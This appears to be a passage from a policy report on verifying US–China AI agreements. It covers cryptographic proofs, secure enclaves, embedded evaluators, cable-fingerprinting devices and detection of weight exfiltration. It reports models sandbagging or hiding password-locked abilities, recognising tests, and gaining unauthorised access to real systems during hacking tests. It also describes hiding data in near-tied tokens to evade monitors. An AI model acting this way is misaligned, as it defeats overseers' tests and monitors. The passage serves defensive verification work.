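Proofs also can't establish where data came from. A laboratory might prove that it trained on a file with a certain hash but falsely describe the file as school textbooks, when a forbidden model had written half of it. An agreed program could search the file for banned material, and the laboratory could prove the result, but the program might miss some of that material.

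The statement may also be true but irrelevant. If a model hides an ability during a test, the laboratory can honestly prove a misleadingly low score. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a broader guarantee of safety.

One proposal gives proofs a larger role during a pause on training. Chips could keep serving permitted models, and proofs or repeated samples would show that they were doing so. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the effort into this approach. Checks on training are harder to build, but they would allow some training to continue.

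Proofs would not be ready at the start of a pause in AI training. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), the blogger David (in Somerville) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The data centres could reopen once better verification tools were available. If so, states would need inspectors first, and proofs might later reduce how much the inspectors had to see.

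### Calculating with hidden data

In the zkLLMPoT protocol, the laboratory sees the test questions, which is a problem if they contain dangerous biology. Two other techniques could hide the questions from the laboratory and the weights from the questions' owner.

In secure multi-party computation, several computers each hold a share of the data that reveals nothing by itself. For example, if the secret is 42, one computer might hold 17 and another 25. They calculate with their shares and combine only the final results. Homomorphic encryption lets one computer calculate with encrypted data and produce an encrypted answer that only the key holder can read.

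*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that both methods add significant overhead, which in multi-party computation comes largely from messages between the computers. Neither method alone shows that a state supplied its real model. The state would still have to show that the weights it used match a hash it deposited earlier.

Much faster checks exist for states willing to reveal more. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes one in which the prover hashes the whole calculation and reveals a few randomly chosen paths through it. The hashing takes 5.8 milliseconds and the checking takes about 12. But each proof contains some of the model's weights, so a rival that collected enough proofs could reconstruct much of the model.

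### Would the mathematics last?

HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers could not forge, had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the scheme's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic's report, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

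Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack doesn't break the proof systems described here. Sable and FlashProve rely on hash functions, while zkLLMPoT relies on discrete logarithms, an older problem that a large quantum computer could solve. Solberg puts the chance that a false proof passes at 2^-103, or about one in 10^31. But if an attack halved that exponent, a forger would need only about 3 × 10^15 attempts, which a government could probably manage.

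The larger worry for a treaty is that one side may know about a weakness before the other. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December 2026 says the companies had restricted access to their latest findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They had already told the US government about the weaknesses, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. Beijing presumably hasn't seen the details. If Washington now proposed a particular proof system, Chinese negotiators would have to wonder whether American officials already knew how to forge its proofs.

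Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of zero-knowledge proofs, argued for careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country. A treaty could require each state to warn the other about flaws in the methods they share. An intelligence agency might be reluctant to comply, and it would be hard to detect that it had withheld a warning.

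Hash functions can also become insecure over time. Ronald Rivest published MD5 in 1992, and researchers found two files with the same MD5 hash in 2004. SHA-1, published in 1995, was broken in the same way in 2017. With a broken hash function, a state could prepare a harmless file and a forbidden one with the same hash, and show inspectors whichever suited it. That would undermine the incident logs and chip registers as well as the proofs.

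A treaty meant to last 30 years should plan to replace its cryptography at least once. The states could use two unrelated hash functions from the start, so that a forger would have to break both. When one began to look weak, they could hash the stored files again with a stronger function and deposit the new hashes before anyone could exploit the weakness.

If the cryptography were broken, forged proofs would be a problem only from then on, but a loss of secrecy would also let the rival read data it had already stored. Homomorphic encryption carries that second risk. The method Liang and colleagues use to seal the weights is safer because, if the laboratory mixes in fresh random numbers, the seal hides the weights however much computing power an attacker has. A break would still allow forgeries.

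### What the statement gives away

A zero-knowledge proof reveals less about the data than any other check of a model, because the weights never leave the laboratory and the rival gets only a verdict (grade 1 on the leak scale). Without the zero-knowledge property, each proof leaks a little information, and the leaks accumulate. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would expose a secret model's weights.

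The statement being proved may reveal information about the model even if the proof itself does not. Liang and colleagues assume that the auditor knows the model's architecture, which a leading laboratory would usually keep secret because it would help a rival copy the model (grade 4). Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would hide most of the architecture, so a rival could infer only the number of layers and the approximate size.

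A missing proof can also reveal information about the model. If the whole-number copy sometimes disagrees with the original model, an honest state will occasionally fail to prove an answer that its model really gave. Song shows that these failures depend on hidden numbers inside the model, so a rival that asked enough questions could use the failures to learn about those numbers.

Revealing a model's exact score is riskier than revealing only whether the score fell below a limit. The zkLLMPoT protocol reveals how well the model predicts texts that the auditor chose, and an unusually good score suggests that the model saw a text during training. Liang and colleagues propose using this to audit for memorised data, but a rival government could submit a page from a classified document to look for evidence that the laboratory had trained on it. To prevent this, the two states could agree to prove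 only whether the score on a large set of questions fell below the limit.

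## Could rivals share safety test results without sharing the model?

A mathematical proof can confirm a test score, but somebody still has to write the test, decide how hard to probe the model and judge what the score means. Two rival states could share this work in four ways, each more intrusive than the last.

| Commitment | Claim to check | How ready is the check? | What a cheat could hide | What the rival learns |
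|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange test methods | "We test our models like this" | Each side can try out the methods now, but can't confirm their use | Better tests, or tests it never runs | How to test, but nothing about any one model |
| Exchange scores | "The model with this hash scored 12%" | States could deposit hashes now and check the scores later | Dangerous models it left out | Capability levels (grade 2) |
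| Run the rival's tests at home | "It scored below the limit on your questions" | Prototypes exist, but none that a hostile state couldn't break | Abilities the model doesn't show in the test | A verdict (grade 1) or a score (grade 2) |
| Let an outsider test the model | "An independent evaluator found the risk low" | Companies already do this with evaluators they choose | Anything outside the agreed access | Operating detail (grade 3), or more if the tester keeps the model's answers |

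So far, the US and China have publicly discussed exchanging only test methods. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that Bessent, in remarks released on 11 November 2026, said the governments planned to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models and testing them before release. The article mentions no plan to exchange scores or give access to models.

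Exchanging methods would still be useful. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that no single research team can explore all the worthwhile ideas for tests. American researchers could try a Chinese method on a model whose weights anyone can download and check whether they get the result the Chinese side reported. A matching result would show that the method works, but not that Chinese laboratories use it on their unreleased models. Sharing methods can also help a rival build better models. For example, automatically graded hacking exercises are useful for training a model to hack.

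Test scores reveal more and are harder to believe, because a state could make them up or leave out its most dangerous models. If the state deposited hashes of the model and the test records on the day of the test, inspectors could at least check the score later.

### Hidden models and hidden questions

When a state runs its rival's tests at home, each side has a secret to protect. Suppose American biologists have written 500 questions to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a laboratory in Beijing has a new model to test. The biologists don't want the laboratory to see the questions, and the laboratory won't send them the weights.

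Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a way to bring the two together inside a secure enclave. The test of the Beijing model would go like this:

1. The enclave starts from published software and creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. It sends both sides an attestation that shows which software is running and that the public key belongs to the enclave.
2. The laboratory and the biologists check the attestation. Each then encrypts its files so that only the enclave can open them.
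3. The enclave decrypts the files and takes hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.
4. It runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops either side's code from interfering with the rest of the enclave.
5. It releases a single score and a signed statement that links the score to the three hashes. A public log keeps the statement.

The biologists check the model's hash against the one the laboratory deposited when training ended, so they know which file got the score without seeing the weights or the answers.

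Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and tested an 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The enclave ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 2.2 times as much as similar processors without an enclave and about 48 times as much as an AI chip. It processed only 1.84 tokens a second. A test with 10,000 questions at 4,000 tokens each would cost about $2,300, but a single enclave would need 250 days to finish it.

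Newer hardware removes most of this overhead. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves on AI chips to reduce it to perhaps five times, and Yin and Wang later reported a much lower figure for the B300. One enclave can include at most eight B300s, which together have about 2.3 terabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte, so one enclave may be large enough to test a leading model even though it is too small to train one.

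Another limitation of the prototype is that Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model to 4 bits per weight to fit it into the enclave. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an AI chip. As with the whole-number copies used in mathematical proofs, a gap of that size could change the result of a safety test, so the enclave should test the model in the form that people will use.

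Both sides also have to trust the enclave's maker, which in the prototype was Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several makers' enclaves, so that each side can choose which result to believe. An attacker would then have to break all the enclaves to fake every result, but could steal the weights or the questions by breaking any one of them.

A hostile owner can attack an enclave, and the British pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined didn't test that danger. Rival states would therefore probably want to follow the same steps in a checking facility instead.

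### Who checks the test?

The laboratory in Beijing has its own reason to worry, because it can't see the Americans' questions. Some might test what the model knows about Chinese missiles rather than biology. The test program could also hide stolen data in the score.

The two sides can publish the program and keep only the questions secret, but the questions are harder to deal with. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor shows them to a regulator, who approves them before the test. The US and China have no common regulator, so they would need someone else they both trusted to read the questions.

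The IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, is the best-known inspectorate that rivals accept. Its inspectors come from many countries, report to the agency instead of to their own governments, and must keep what they learn about a plant confidential. States can still influence who inspects them, as Iran did in 2023 when it barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. The example is also less encouraging for the US and China because, as recognised nuclear-weapon states, they decide which of their sites the agency may inspect, and its inspectors stay out of their weapons programmes.

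The Chemical Weapons Convention's "managed access" rules let a state protect secrets during an inspection. The state may cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers and have inspectors choose a limited number of buildings at random. It may also restrict sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists, much as a secure enclave could release only the verdict of a safety test. In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' doubts another way. Negotiators wrote these rules for challenge inspections, which have long gone unused, so nobody knows how well the rules would work with a hostile host.

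Testing a model also takes more judgement than testing a chemical sample. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. An international inspectorate would have to hire people whom AI companies pay extremely well.

A neutral state could host the tests. Singapore has good relations with both governments and its own AI safety institute, a public body that studies and tests advanced models. But Singaporean companies now need US licences for the most advanced chips, so Washington could decide whether a test centre there got the chips it needed.

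Britain's institute has more experience with leading models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit that surveyed AI companies, that the US and UK institutes had helped test its models. OpenAI also said that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. But Britain is a close American ally and shares intelligence with Washington, so Beijing would hardly consider its institute neutral. A panel with one American, one Chinese and one member from a third country, based on the same idea as Cankaya's three computer clusters, might be easier to accept.

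### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The nearest existing practice is in private companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the information to outsiders, who publish their evidence and conclusions. A state under a treaty might, for similar reasons, show outside evaluators information it can't publish.

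OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models. Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI, and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, have published terms that differ from those METR has at Anthropic.

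| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, no published end date | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company can remove | Certain sensitive findings, but it has no veto | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
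| What the evaluator can reveal about the limits | Whether its findings depended on redacted evidence | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't block METR's reports. OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access, but the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's embedded assessment pilots don't meet that pledge. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce itself calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

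A treaty could borrow some rules from the pilots. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's staff say in conversation unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential. Treaty inspectors would need the same right, because otherwise readers couldn't tell whether a report that showed no problems had been censored.

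METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how redaction works in practice. METR published its main conclusions, including an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

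A report like this would be of little use to China unless it already trusted METR, because nobody else could check the conclusion without the missing evidence. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and a treaty could set up a similar committee. Chinese officials on that committee would see the American secrets that the redactions are meant to protect, but without them there, China would have to trust the committee's members.

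Evaluators may also hold back if they depend on a company's goodwill. In early 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company approved what METR disclosed about it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the wish to keep good relations influenced the process. Treaty inspectors would need a right to return that didn't depend on how the last visit went.

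Preparing records for outside reviewers can reveal incidents that a developer's own search missed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, staff discovered that the search had missed some. The missed records contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

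All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. If a test supplied by China sent an American model into a real hospital's network, that would be the kind of incident the two governments' alert channel is for.

### How much does a low score prove?

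The signed statement from an enclave supports only the claim that the model with a certain hash got a certain score on certain questions. Showing that the public is using the same model takes a separate check.

Even the score has a margin of error. Suppose the limit is 20% and a model would get exactly 20% right on an endless supply of similar questions. On a test of 500 questions, it would score between about 16.5% and 23.5% in 95% of cases. With 10,000 questions, the range narrows to 19.2–20.8%. The states would need to agree on the number of questions and on how to handle results close to the limit. They should also limit retakes, since a state with unlimited attempts would eventually get a score low enough to pass.

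A high score is good evidence that a model has an ability, provided it hasn't memorised the answers, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that developers could train a model to hide a chosen ability unless the prompt included a password. A state could present a model weakened in this way, and its hash would still be genuine.

Testers can try to recover a hidden ability by training the model further. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found that training a password-locked model on a few good examples often recovered the hidden ability. An enclave or checking facility could do this training before the test and delete the altered model afterwards. But this would take more computing power, and the laboratory would have to let a rival's program train its model on dangerous material.

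A model may also behave differently in a test even if its developer never instructed it to. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason why testing only the finished model is not enough. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models might recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes. A treaty test would be especially easy to recognise if it used the same format every time. Testers could disguise it as the laboratory's ordinary work, but they would need operating details to know what that work looks like.

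Apollo argues that a test of the finished model could not have prevented the incident in which an OpenAI agent got into an environment at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A promise to test models before release therefore does not cover the months when a laboratory uses them internally. The states could agree to test several checkpoints from each training run, but this would reveal how quickly the model was improving.

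METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report suggest how much doubt can remain after an assessment by outsiders. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's review was fairly light, using only the internal version of the report and no employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but requested no redactions.

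For a second review, METR saw much more non-public data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The additional access led METR to question a judgement that outsiders would otherwise have had to accept, but METR and Anthropic researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

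If friendly evaluators with this much access can't rule out misalignment, a test score exchanged between rivals can't either. It could still support a more modest promise, such as restricting any model that shows dangerous skills in a test. To cheat, a state would have to deliberately weaken the model or swap it for another, and a staff member might reveal that.

### Answers that could train a rival's model

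A rival can learn how capable a model is from its test scores. Scores on 30 subjects would also show where a laboratory is ahead and where it is struggling. Even the existence of an unreleased model can be a secret. METR (2026) gives each one an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers working on an evaluation see the model's answers.

The answers themselves are valuable because a developer can train a model on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown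 rivals*, 2026).

Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. Accounts differ on how much China has gained from it. An unnamed American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

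While this dispute is unresolved, Washington is unlikely to let Chinese testers ask an unreleased American model unlimited questions. Even a modest number of answers could help a rival. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues greatly improved a Chinese model's mathematics by training it on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from a Google model. A safety test of 10,000 questions would produce ten times as many answers, although answers about biology would do little for a model's mathematics. The most useful material for distillation is the raw reasoning a model writes before it answers. Companies often hide this from customers, but OpenAI will show it to Transluce's evaluators.

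OpenAI limits the risk of distillation by having Transluce's staff work on its premises and on devices it provides. An enclave goes further by never releasing the model's answers. But reading the answers and the reasoning is one of the best ways to notice that a model has recognised a test or is holding back, so a check that prevents distillation more completely leaves the tester less able to find out why the score was low.

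A second model inside the enclave could read every answer and report how many looked suspicious, but both states would have to trust its judgement, and the tested model might fool it. Human testers could instead read a random sample on the laboratory's premises and leave without copies. If a model wrote in 2% of its answers that it was probably being tested, a sample of 200 would have a 98% chance of including at least one such answer. The testers would remember some of what they read, but 200 answers would be of little use for training a model without copies.

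## Could a state check that a restricted model is not being deployed?

A safety test achieves little if a model that fails it goes into use anyway. Two states could therefore promise to restrict certain models, such as those that do too well on an agreed test of hacking skill. How each state could check that the other has kept this promise depends on the kind of deployment.

| Kind of deployment | Example | Who can see it |
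|---|---|---|
| Public release | Anyone can open an account and ask the model questions | Anyone, including the rival |
| Private sale | A company rents the model to a bank or an army | The seller and the customer |
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and AI agents use the model to write code | The developer |
| Publication of the weights | The developer puts the file on a public website | Anyone, including the rival |

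A rival can notice a public release or a published model file without inspectors, but a state could offer the public a restricted model under an approved model's name. Private sales and internal use happen inside data centres, so a rival would need some access to check for them.

A state's claim that it is not running a restricted model is hard to prove because it is a negative claim. Under the leading proposal, the two states would make a positive claim instead. They would agree on a list of approved models, and each would show that everything leaving its data centres came from a model on the list. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes applying the list to internal use as well. That rule would presumably need an exception for safety research, since a laboratory can't study a dangerous model without running it.

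### A device on every outside cable

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, from June 2026, describes a device that would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world. An answer to a customer of a data centre in Guizhou would go through these steps:

1. The chips produce the answer and send it towards the outside in small packets. The device intercepts the packets just before they reach the gateway that encrypts them.
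2. The device overwrites the parts of each packet that are not content, such as port numbers, because the operators could use them to carry a hidden signal.
3. It holds the packets for a moment and releases them on a fixed schedule, so the gaps between them can't carry a signal either.
4. It hashes the content of a group of packets and sends the hash to the American inspectors. An optical splitter gives the Chinese operators a copy, so they can confirm that nothing else went out.
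5. The operators store the question, the answer and a note of which model produced it.
6. Months later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random. The operators bring the matching questions, answers and models to the checking facility, which repeats the calculations and confirms that each model is on the list.

If a restricted model wrote one of those answers, the operators can't pass the last step honestly, because no approved model produces that answer to that question. They also can't supply a different answer, because it wouldn't match the hash.

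The numbers that the device writes into the packets in step 2 must be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack connections. But whoever chose the numbers could use them to send messages, so each government supplies its own number generator. Each generator sends a hash of its next number before revealing the number itself, and the device then combines the two numbers. If the numbers are 7 and 5, for example, the device might add them and keep the last digit, 2. Neither government can steer the result without knowing the other's number in advance.

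If the operators have misreported 0.1% of the outputs, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported output, however many outputs the data centre produces. But 0.1% of a large data centre's output is a lot of text. With 100,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, it would be about 17 billion tokens a day.

The operators also have to keep everything they might later need to show. The designers estimate that a site of that size would store at most 1,260 petabytes a year. The figure is that high mostly because they assume about 200 bytes of formatting around each token. The hard disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

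Nobody has built the device yet. The designers' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits, about 2,600 times as much. Specialised hardware could probably close that gap. Researchers at Rice University have built a switch that cleans packets in a similar way at such speeds, and the German stock exchange monitors its trading network with dozens of comparable recording devices, though neither system had to satisfy two hostile governments.

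The design also assumes that data has no other way out of the building, which guards and sensors would have to ensure. It focuses on answers to customers, but file transfers, staff logins and routine messages between machines use the same cables. It is not yet known whether a state could account for all of that traffic. Operators could hide a restricted model's answers in any category of traffic they didn't have to explain.

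### Almost the same answer

The last step works only if repeating a calculation gives the same result. Language models generate each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If the operators record the seed, the facility can reproduce them.

Rounding is harder to reproduce because the batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, and therefore the last digits of the result. This rarely affects the text, but if "big" and "large" are almost tied as the next word, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model outputs.

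*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) checked honest answers from four models in this way. Between 0.4% and 1.75% of the tokens came out differently, and 41–87% of the answers contained at least one mismatch. Inspectors who treated every mismatch as cheating would repeatedly accuse an honest state.

Inspectors could tolerate a few mismatches and still notice if the operators had swapped the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) reports that a related method needed only 300 tokens to detect that a server was running a heavily compressed copy of a model instead of the original. A completely different model should be even easier to detect.

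The tolerance, however, leaves room for hidden messages. Where two tokens are nearly tied, a dishonest server could use the choice between them to carry data, and its operators could blame any mismatch on rounding. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates, based on the results of Rinberg and colleagues, that about 0.1 bits per token could still be hidden this way. At that rate, 200,000 chips at full load would leak 40 megabits a second in the worst case, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

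The same channel could carry a restricted model's answers while every visible answer still came from an approved model. Specifying one token takes about 17 bits, so at 40 megabits a second the channel could carry about 2.4 million hidden tokens a second, equal to the output of 1,200 of the chips.

### Matching every digit

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that inspectors may not need to tolerate any mismatches. On each of seven Nvidia products, ten runs with the same settings gave identical numbers. Two versions of the A100 in different companies' data centres also matched each other. Results differed only when part of the setup changed, such as the chip generation, software or batch size.

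The only real randomness came from a type of routine, found in some software for compressed models, in which parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Such routines are now rare in software for running models, and a treaty could forbid them.

If the operators record the setup, including one extra number per step for the batch size, the facility can therefore demand an exact match.

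Cankaya's emulator, which imitates a chip's rounding in software, runs on ordinary processors. It matched all 71 million intermediate values in one test of Qwen3 4B's attention layer, which relates each token to earlier ones. For the model's other main type of layer, it matched every value on four kinds of Nvidia chip. With Nvidia's standard software library, it failed only on the H100 with 100-token texts, where the library used a proprietary routine and 38% of the values in one step differed. There were no differences with texts of 250 tokens or more.

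This would take little enough computation to do every day. Suppose the facility checks 3,200 conversations averaging 6,000 tokens, and the model uses 100 billion weights per token. That takes about 3.8 × 10^18 operations, which three large server processors could in theory do in a day. Cankaya expects imitating the rounding to take at least ten times as much work, so the facility might need 30 processors or more.

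When every digit has to match, a server can no longer pass off a hidden message as a rounding error. Exact matching might also reveal extra requests that a server secretly answered in the same batch, because they can change the rounding of the declared answers. This doesn't always work, because some batch sizes give identical results, especially when the chip is reading a long prompt. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes results independent of batch size, which makes answers easier to repeat but removes this clue.

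Cankaya tested only Nvidia chips, and tested the emulator only on a small model that uses all its weights for every token. Most leading models use only some of their weights for each token. Repeated runs of several models of this kind on real chips matched exactly, so extending the emulator to them appears to be engineering work. The emulator would also have to cover Huawei's chips before American inspectors could rely on the method throughout China. Extending the method to training would take longer, because training software uses the order-dependent routines more often.

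### Catching thieves

The declaring state has its own reason to recompute its models' answers. A foreign intelligence service that took over a server running a secret model could smuggle the weights out a few bits at a time inside ordinary replies. Encryption and firewalls wouldn't stop this, because the server has to send replies to its users.

Rinberg and colleagues proposed logging every question, answer and random seed, and having a separate, well-protected server recheck a random sample. Rechecking an answer takes less compute than generating it, because a model can process a finished text all at once instead of token by token. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a Chinese model with 30 billion weights, the check cut the information a thief could send unnoticed to less than 0.5% of the maximum, which slows a theft at least 200-fold. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than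 200 days instead of about one, and a better model may have replaced it by then.

They judged each token separately and left the operator to decide when to raise an alarm. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues raised an alarm at the first token that the rule classed as dangerous, it went off in more than 98% of simulated streams of 250 honest answers and completely missed one simple kind of theft.

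Their own method combines weak evidence from many answers into a suspicion score, which starts at 1 and triggers an alarm at 200. The score rises when an answer contains mismatches that rounding is unlikely to explain, and can fall otherwise. As long as the traffic resembles the honest traffic used to set up the monitor, the chance of it ever raising a false alarm stays below 1%, however long it runs.

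The method detected thieves who didn't know the seed in every simulated stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. Thieves who knew the seed could stay closer to the near-ties that cause honest mismatches. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor missed a leak of 0.03 bits per token in all 1,000 streams of 250 answers. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about 8,500 tokens, or about 14 answers of average length. The method therefore protects a huge weights file much better than a password.

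Keri Warr, who co-wrote both papers, works at Anthropic, and an AI company might well install such a system for its own security. A treaty could then build on equipment that laboratories already ran and understood. The equipment would need stronger protection under a treaty, because the owner of the logs would be the party under suspicion, whereas a company looking for thieves can trust its own logs and checking server.

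### Approved models, forbidden uses

Repeating a calculation shows which model produced an answer, but not why somebody asked the question. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to detect. A request to look for flaws in a hospital's software could come from the hospital's security team or from an attacker, and the model's calculations would be the same for both.

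An AI model inside the checking facility could read the sampled conversations and release only a short judgement. The Agentic Witnessing protocol allows four judgements: true, false, unsure and error. But the conversations may contain instructions meant to mislead the model, and it can also make mistakes without being misled. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 3,200 conversations a day, the two governments would have 32 false alarms to argue about every day.

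Inspectors may later detect cheating that they missed at first, because the operators must keep the records and the facility can reread old conversations with better software. A state that cheated in 2027 would also have to avoid detection by the models available in 2030.

The device on the outside cables also records only what leaves the building. If a laboratory used a restricted model to help develop its next one, the code, experiments and results could stay on the same cluster for weeks. This may be the most important kind of internal use, because it could speed up AI development. To detect it, inspectors would have to account for how the chips' time was used or tap the cables between the chips, which carry far more data than the outside cables.

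### One server in a basement

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A server with eight B300 chips can hold a model with a trillion weights and draws only about 12 kilowatts, so satellites and power records have almost no chance of revealing such a server in an office basement. At 2,000 tokens per chip per second, it would still produce more than a billion tokens a day.

Small deployments can escape notice at monitored sites too. A data centre with 100,000 chips might send out 29 billion answers a day, averaging 600 tokens each. If a restricted model wrote one in every hundred million, it would answer about 290 questions a day. Inspectors who checked 3,200 answers a day for a year would have about a 1% chance of finding any of the restricted model's answers.

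The method is therefore much better at detecting mass deployment than selective use. A company that secretly served a restricted model to millions of customers would need many chips and send out a great deal of text, so inspectors would probably catch it within days. A few dozen intelligence officers could probably keep using the same model undetected. That matters less if the restriction is meant to prevent fraud by millions of users, but a great deal if it is meant to stop one skilled team from breaking into a power grid.

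### Published weights

A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would be the easiest of these promises to check. The rival could download any published file and compare its hash with the one the declaring state deposited for the restricted model. A slightly altered copy wouldn't match, but the facility could compare the two files directly. The state might claim that a thief had published the model, which would be harder to disprove.

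A state that detects the publication of a restricted model's weights cannot reverse it. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model on a file-sharing network, about a week after Meta had announced it would share them with approved researchers. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already downloaded the file and passed it on. A state that breaks a limit on chips can hand over or destroy the extra ones, but nobody can recall a file from thousands of private computers. An agreement would therefore have to prevent publication, for example by requiring a safety test and a waiting period first.

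Published weights also undermine the other restrictions. Anyone with enough chips can run the model in a building that has no device on its cables, in a country that has not signed an agreement. Users can modify the model, and the developer cannot refuse their requests or close their accounts. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall connects the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models with the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer.

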